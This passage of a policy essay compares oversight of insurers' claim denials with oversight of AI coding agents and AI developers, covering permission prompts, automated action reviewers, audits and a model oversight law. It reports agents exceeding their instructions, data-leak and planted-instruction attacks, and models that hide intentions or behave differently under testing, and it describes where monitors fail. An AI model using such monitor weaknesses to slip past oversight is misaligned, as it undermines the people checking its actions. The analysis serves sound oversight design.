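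### Independent medical review

When an insurer denies a treatment as medically unnecessary, American patients can often appeal to doctors outside the company. In California, a patient must first complain to the insurer and wait up to 30 days, or three in urgent cases, according to *SB 363* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Health's analysis of a proposed law. An outside organisation then decides whether the treatment is necessary for that patient, based on scientific evidence, professional standards or expert opinion. If it finds the treatment necessary, the insurer must pay.

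A company's second reviewer has the same employer as the first. External review addresses this problem, which the other designs don't fully address. Nick van Terheyden, for example, got his vitamin D test paid for only when his appeal went outside Cigna.

Outside reviewers often overturn insurers' denials. A JAMA Internal Medicine study covered 51,394 New York cases, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Many denied health insurance claims are overturned*. The share that reviewers overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported, and ranged from about 36% to 85% depending on the insurer. Figures for Pennsylvania are in the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration's Independent External Review Helps Hundreds of Consumers*, and figures for injured workers in California are in Insurance Journal (2026).

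| Review system | Period | Cases | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Department of Managed Health Care | 2023 | 2,838 | 72%, including 21% that insurers reversed themselves after the patient applied |
| California, Department of Insurance | 2023 | 221 | 61% |
| New York | May 2019 to December 2025 | 51,394 | 46.7% |
| Pennsylvania | Since 2024 | Not given | About 48% |
| California workers' compensation | 2025 | Not given | 10.2% |

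The review has probably stayed real partly because the reviewers don't work for the insurer and see more than codes. The New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's *Semi-Annual Legislative Report* describes a reversal as a finding that reviewers reach after considering all the medical information. By then, someone has also argued the patient's side. The insurer has to follow the result, whereas Europe's outside bodies for social media disputes can't issue binding decisions. The caseload is also small enough for someone to read the cases, with California's larger programme handling about 11 per working day.

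As with social media appeals, a reversal rate doesn't measure how careful the reviewers are. Some patients may also have won by sending new evidence, a possibility raised in ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Rates also vary by state. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a University of California San Francisco study of four states, in which reviewers overturned most denials in California but upheld more than two-thirds in Washington.

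The gap between the 10.2% for injured workers and the 72% for other Californians may arise because the two systems handle very different disputes. Drugs made up 31% of the workers' requests, and opioids were the largest group of those drugs. It's also possible that one set of reviewers is too strict or the other too lenient. Mixing test cases into both sets of reviewers' work would help settle the question.

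The biggest weakness of outside review is that so few patients reach it. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on the federal health insurance marketplace denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials to the insurer, which usually upheld its decision. They took at least 5,881, or roughly one in 14,000, to an outside reviewer. Medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials, and many of the other denials concerned paperwork or excluded services. Even if just one denial in 20 was medical, outside reviewers saw only about one in 700 of those. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers thought they had a legal right to appeal to an outside reviewer.

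Sending every denial to outside reviewers would solve this, but it would also recreate the original queue and the pressure to clear it cheaply. Outside review could also become a formality if insurers chose the reviewers and gave repeat business to those who tended to agree with them. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the cases itself.

### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux has a broader theory of why this kind of independence helps. It builds on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that citizens can trust a democracy partly because its institutions assume that officials may abuse their power. Elections, courts and limited terms are forms of this institutionalised distrust. Laux would apply the same distrust to human oversight of AI, mainly in public bodies, by designing it for overseers who may lack skill or have bad incentives.

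The theory separates people who can influence a decision before it is made from those who check or correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Laux proposes six principles for them:

1. Organisations should justify their oversight with evidence that it works.
2. Auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on one client for repeat work.
3. Groups should make some decisions together.
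4. No oversight body should have unlimited power.
5. People should be able to appeal and hold overseers to account.
6. Organisations should publish how the oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to capture them, but it also removes people who have learned how the system works. In general, the six principles protect better against bad incentives than against a lack of skill.

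The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but Laux notes that two are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgments. Three reviewers might not help either. If each independently catches 40% of the software's wrongful denials, a majority vote catches only about 35%. If any one reviewer can block a denial, the group catches 78%. But if each reviewer also wrongly changes 3% of correct denials, the group would wrongly change about 9% under that rule. Adding reviewers makes up for their lack of skill only if the voting rule suits the kind of mistake that matters most.

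### Protecting reviewers who disagree

A reviewer may spot a mistake and still click "agree" because disagreeing would cause trouble at work. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys American bills that address this problem from the worker's side. Some only require human involvement. Others give workers authority over the software, require them to gather their own evidence, or reserve certain tasks for people, such as a nurse's assessment of a patient.

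Simply requiring human review can backfire. Some bills excuse a company from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, which Khan says can turn even a cursory review into an "escape clause". Bills that give workers authority over the system are more useful. The federal Right to Override Act, proposed in 2025, would let healthcare workers reject a system's output when their professional judgment favours the patient. A 2026 California bill, AB 2575, would protect them from liability when AI causes harm. Another, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model, and an earlier version also banned performance metrics that could pressure workers into agreeing with the model.

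The provision on metrics may be the most important of these, because a right to override means little if using it hurts a worker's ratings. UnitedHealth's reported goal for the length of rehabilitation stays could have put such pressure on its staff. Crootof and colleagues describe similar pressure on doctors who prescribe opioids. Many states require these doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk. The algorithm's maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes to a high-scoring patient risks prosecution.

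Stronger rights to disagree also let reviewers act more on their own biases. Green cites research in which judges often overrode risk scores in harsher and racially biased ways. Immunity for every reviewer would also protect a doctor who signed thousands of denials without reading them. A better design would protect people who disagree or report a problem, and hold the employer liable when workloads make careful review impossible.

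Khan explains that unions also support human review because automation can take away workers' skills and authority and eventually lower their pay. Union support usually helps the public too, since a reviewer with time and authority is more likely to catch a mistake. But workers' interests conflict with the public's when reviewers add more errors than they remove. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals may defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, and that protecting doctors' jobs harms patients if it leads to more injuries. Laws on reviewers' working conditions are therefore easier to justify than laws that only require a human to be present.

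Retaliation can be hard to prove, especially against contractors, because a vendor can just stop offering them shifts. Khan sees collective bargaining agreements as useful templates, since unions can fit the rules to each workplace. Those agreements would do little for outsourced reviewers who have no union.

### Penalties for losing appeals

Publishing results lets patients and regulators compare companies, and penalties give companies a reason to improve. But publication alone has achieved little in US health insurance. The marketplace insurers in KFF's analysis denied between 3% and 36% of in-network claims, and the reason they gave most often was "other". The federal government has not used these data to oversee the insurers.

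California's SB 363 would have gone further. It would have fined any insurer with at least ten independent reviews in a year if patients won more than half of them in either main category of care. The fine would start at $25,000, rise to between $50,000 and $200,000 for a second violation, and be at least $500,000 for each one after that. Each reversal above the 50% threshold would count as a separate violation, so an insurer that lost 60 of 100 reviews in one category would owe at least $4 million. The Senate passed the bill, but an Assembly committee held it back on August 13, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 363* (2026).

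Insurers' trade associations argued that qualified clinicians can reasonably disagree, so losing a review doesn't prove that a denial was careless. This objection is reasonable, especially when an insurer has few reviews. An insurer that loses 45% of its reviews in the long run would have about a 26% chance of losing at least six in a year with ten reviews. Requiring a larger minimum number of reviews, or averaging over several years, would make the penalty fairer.

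The bill would have counted reversals that an insurer made after the patient applied for outside review, so insurers couldn't improve their rate by reversing denials at that stage. They could still reverse a denial earlier, when the patient first complained, and keep refusing patients who didn't. That would help patients who complain without improving the first review. Basing penalties on a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, would avoid this problem, though the state would have to pay for more reviews.

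### Testing the reviewer, or doing without one

Green would have agencies settle much of this before they start using an algorithm. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the software is, as Green believes police facial recognition is. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well independent tests support the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
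|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; software only if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people; software only if research shows a benefit |

The agency would have to test the software together with the people who would use it. Researchers would start with volunteers in a laboratory, then repeat the experiment with the professionals who would do the job. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the reviewers performed their oversight role and decisions improved, and it would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. It would also have to publish its case for using the algorithm and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this approval step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using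 surveillance technology.

A test forces an agency to say what the reviewer should achieve. Green contrasts this with *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since a score can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change any.

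The proposal responds most directly to evidence that reviewers miss mistakes, but it would be slow, and results from testing one model may have little bearing on its replacement. Professionals may also pay more attention in a laboratory than at the end of a shift. If the vendor ran the test and a busy council approved the report without reading it, the procedure would be as much a formality as the review it was meant to fix. Private companies would also need a different approving body, such as a regulator.

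For decisions in the one cell of the table where software can decide mostly alone, a law could drop routine sign-off and set a maximum error rate. Crootof and colleagues note that requiring better algorithms avoids the errors a human reviewer might introduce. Suppose the law let software reject bills as duplicates if no more than 0.5% of those rejections were wrong. An independent checker would need to find no mistakes in a random sample of about 600 rejections to be 95% confident that the software met the standard. At a 0.5% error rate, a reviewer who caught 80% of mistakes but wrongly changed 1% of correct results would introduce more errors than they corrected.

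Lawmakers can sometimes remove the decision itself, so that no reviewer is needed. California's SB 306, which the governor signed in 2025, cuts back prior authorization, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Newly passed California laws tackle prior authorization, private equity in care*.

Regulating accuracy works much better for duplicate bills and exact copies of banned videos than for the woman with the repaired hip, whose physicians may disagree about whether she can manage the stairs. A low average error rate can also hide a group of people for whom the software is nearly always wrong. Even where software decides alone, people should be able to appeal to someone who will read the file, and the hours saved on routine sign-offs could help staff these appeals.

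## Do the same pressures act on oversight of AI agents and AI developers?

The makers of AI agents have already automated much of the routine approval of their agents' actions. An AI agent is a program that works through a task step by step, for example by running commands and editing files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two such agents. By default, both used to ask the user before taking steps that might do damage. The companies chose this safeguard themselves, so they could replace it.

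### Ninety-seven percent approved

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Neither number proves that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful person would also approve.

An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that wouldn't run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

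The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people with their own files at stake may do better. Testers who click without reading also get through more prompts, which could explain some of the decline. Even so, 13.6% is worse than most results for radiologists and bankers.

Many users had stopped reviewing altogether. About half of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written standing, often very broad, rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. These programmers were checking their own agents for their own benefit, with no vendor and no fee per case. That suggests a large number of requests can make review nominal even when it isn't outsourced.

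The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A rejected plan may only reflect a difference of taste, but people do seem to read the agent's requests when these are rare and about something they understand.

### Software that approves software

OpenAI released an automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026, and in August Anthropic made its own, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that constant approval prompts lead users to remove the restrictions, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Prompts also interrupt long tasks. Both companies sell these agents, which get more done when they stop less often.

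OpenAI illustrates its system with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. Without an automated reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person, who would have needed six hours to read them at 30 seconds each. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user about the other three. A person who spent 20 minutes on each of those three would finish in an hour.

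Anthropic's system lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on without further checks. A quick filter, tuned to flag too many actions, screens most others, and a slower check then reviews the flagged ones. In Anthropic's first tests, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

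| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | People | 13.6% |
| The same commands | Anthropic's auto mode | 89% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Auto mode, earlier version | 83% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Auto mode, earlier version | 94.3% |
| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | OpenAI's Auto-review | 90.3% |
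| Artificial attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads | OpenAI's Auto-review | 99.3% |

Each company chose its own tests, so readers can't use the table to rank the products. The 83% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 70 to 91%.

Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that software outperforms a person clicking through dozens of approval prompts. It didn't test people who see three serious requests a day. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

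In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" their work may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. Users can say what they meant better than any program can, which is a good reason to keep asking them even if software does the rest.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checking software so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In the company's tests, showing the software those explanations and the results of the agent's commands made it worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorised. Written rationales had a similar effect in some of the experiments on human reviewers.

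Neither company presents its system as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI warns that its reviewer isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Who pays the checker?

Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. The result favours Anthropic, but the company had no access to the test scenarios beforehand and published the method. It also disclosed that attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time with no reviewer, so auto mode can't have contributed much to the result.

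Outside checks on AI companies as a whole raise the same problem with more at stake. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

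The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates at a White House meeting on December 3. They will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

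An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against. The company chooses the auditor and writes those standards, although the signatories also promised to develop shared ones. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets rules for that work and penalties for doing it badly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would go further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. The embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees, so they would depend less on the company's own answers than Google's first privacy assessor did.

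Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily, including through a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that has also moderated posts for Facebook. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want the company to renew its contract.

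A government could collect fees from all the developers and assign the evaluators itself, or use its own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. But government reviewers can face pressure too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

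### What the auditor may see and do

In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

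The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this arrangement. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

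This is much better than omitting material silently, and Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the risks worse. But METR says the evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust the one it chose. A regulator could look at the redacted material and settle disputes about how to interpret it, as EU law already provides when a credit agency claims trade secrets.

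Access also doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a release. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but those examiners report to agencies that can order a bank to change. Under the accord, a bad finding goes to the company's own board committee, which is supposed to make sure the problem gets fixed. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

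A proposed framework analysed by the Institute for Security and Technology would require a government evaluation before release but wouldn't let the evaluator block the release. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late, so a missed deadline would favour the company under review. By contrast, a rule that makes an insurer pay when nobody has examined the claim works against the insurer when a review is missed.

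Amodei's proposal would give the government power to block risky training. The political scientist Dave Karpf had earlier objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff who care about safety, but he also wants binding rules. Democrats could pass such rules after they take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

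### Where the comparison breaks

Permission prompts for AI agents share the insurers' problem of volume and cost. Audits of AI developers don't, because there are few developers to audit and they have plenty of money. Those audits are vulnerable because the developer chooses the auditor and controls the evidence. In both settings, a complete record can look like proof of oversight when it shows only that someone clicked "approve" or delivered a report.

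An agent's log can be more useful than an insurer's because it can preserve the exact command for someone to check later, though a later check can't undo a leak. An insurer can hold a denial letter until a physician has finished reviewing the file, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to read one.

A physician reviewing a hospital stay also has at least as much medical knowledge as the software contains. By contrast, a programmer may not know what an agent's command will do, and an evaluator may struggle to interpret a model that behaves differently when tested. More time won't help these reviewers if they can't judge what they are reviewing.

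Appeals offer little protection when oversight of AI agents or developers fails. When an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer gets no refusal letter to appeal, and a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never dealt with its developer. Regulators therefore have no overturn rate to examine, and there is no close equivalent to outside medical review.

Rare, severe mistakes are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 actions, a tester would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none, so a good record over a few hundred actions is very weak evidence. But refusing a doubtful action usually does little harm, because the agent can try another method, while a patient whose claim is refused may go without care.

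### Rewriting one clause

Suppose a law says that "a human must approve high-risk actions". A company could comply by showing an employee 400 prompts a day, and it could decide for itself which actions are high-risk. For companies whose agents work on live customer systems, a better version might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. A named employee must approve each action that would permanently delete customer data, send confidential data outside the company, or give anyone new access rights. Approving a type of action in advance does not count.
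2. The employee must see the exact action, the user's original request, the systems and people it would affect, and whether anyone could undo it. An employee who cannot tell what the action would do must refuse it.
3. No employee may decide more than 20 of these requests a day. Requests above that limit must wait, and the agent may not act without an answer.
4. Every three months, an independent tester chosen by the regulator must plant 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests among the real ones, with no possibility that they run. The tester must also check a random sample of actions that no employee saw.
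5. If employees catch fewer than 90 of the harmful requests, or refuse more than ten of the harmless ones, the company must suspend these powers of its agents until it passes a new test. The company, not the employee, is liable for harm that results from a breach of these rules, and it may not penalise an employee for refusing a request.

The limit of 20 makes broad use of agents expensive. A company with 500 such requests a day would need 25 reviewers, or would have to give its agents fewer dangerous powers. Software could still screen the thousands of other actions, and the random sample in the fourth rule would show whether serious ones were missing from the reviewers' queue.

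Each test has only 100 harmful requests, so the pass mark is approximate, and a regulator should combine results from several tests before imposing a heavy fine. It can impose a suspension sooner, because the company can reverse that as soon as its reviewers pass.

The list of actions will also miss some dangers. A regulator would have to update the list after serious incidents, and companies would have to report those incidents even when an employee had approved the action. Otherwise the approval would again shift the blame to the employee.
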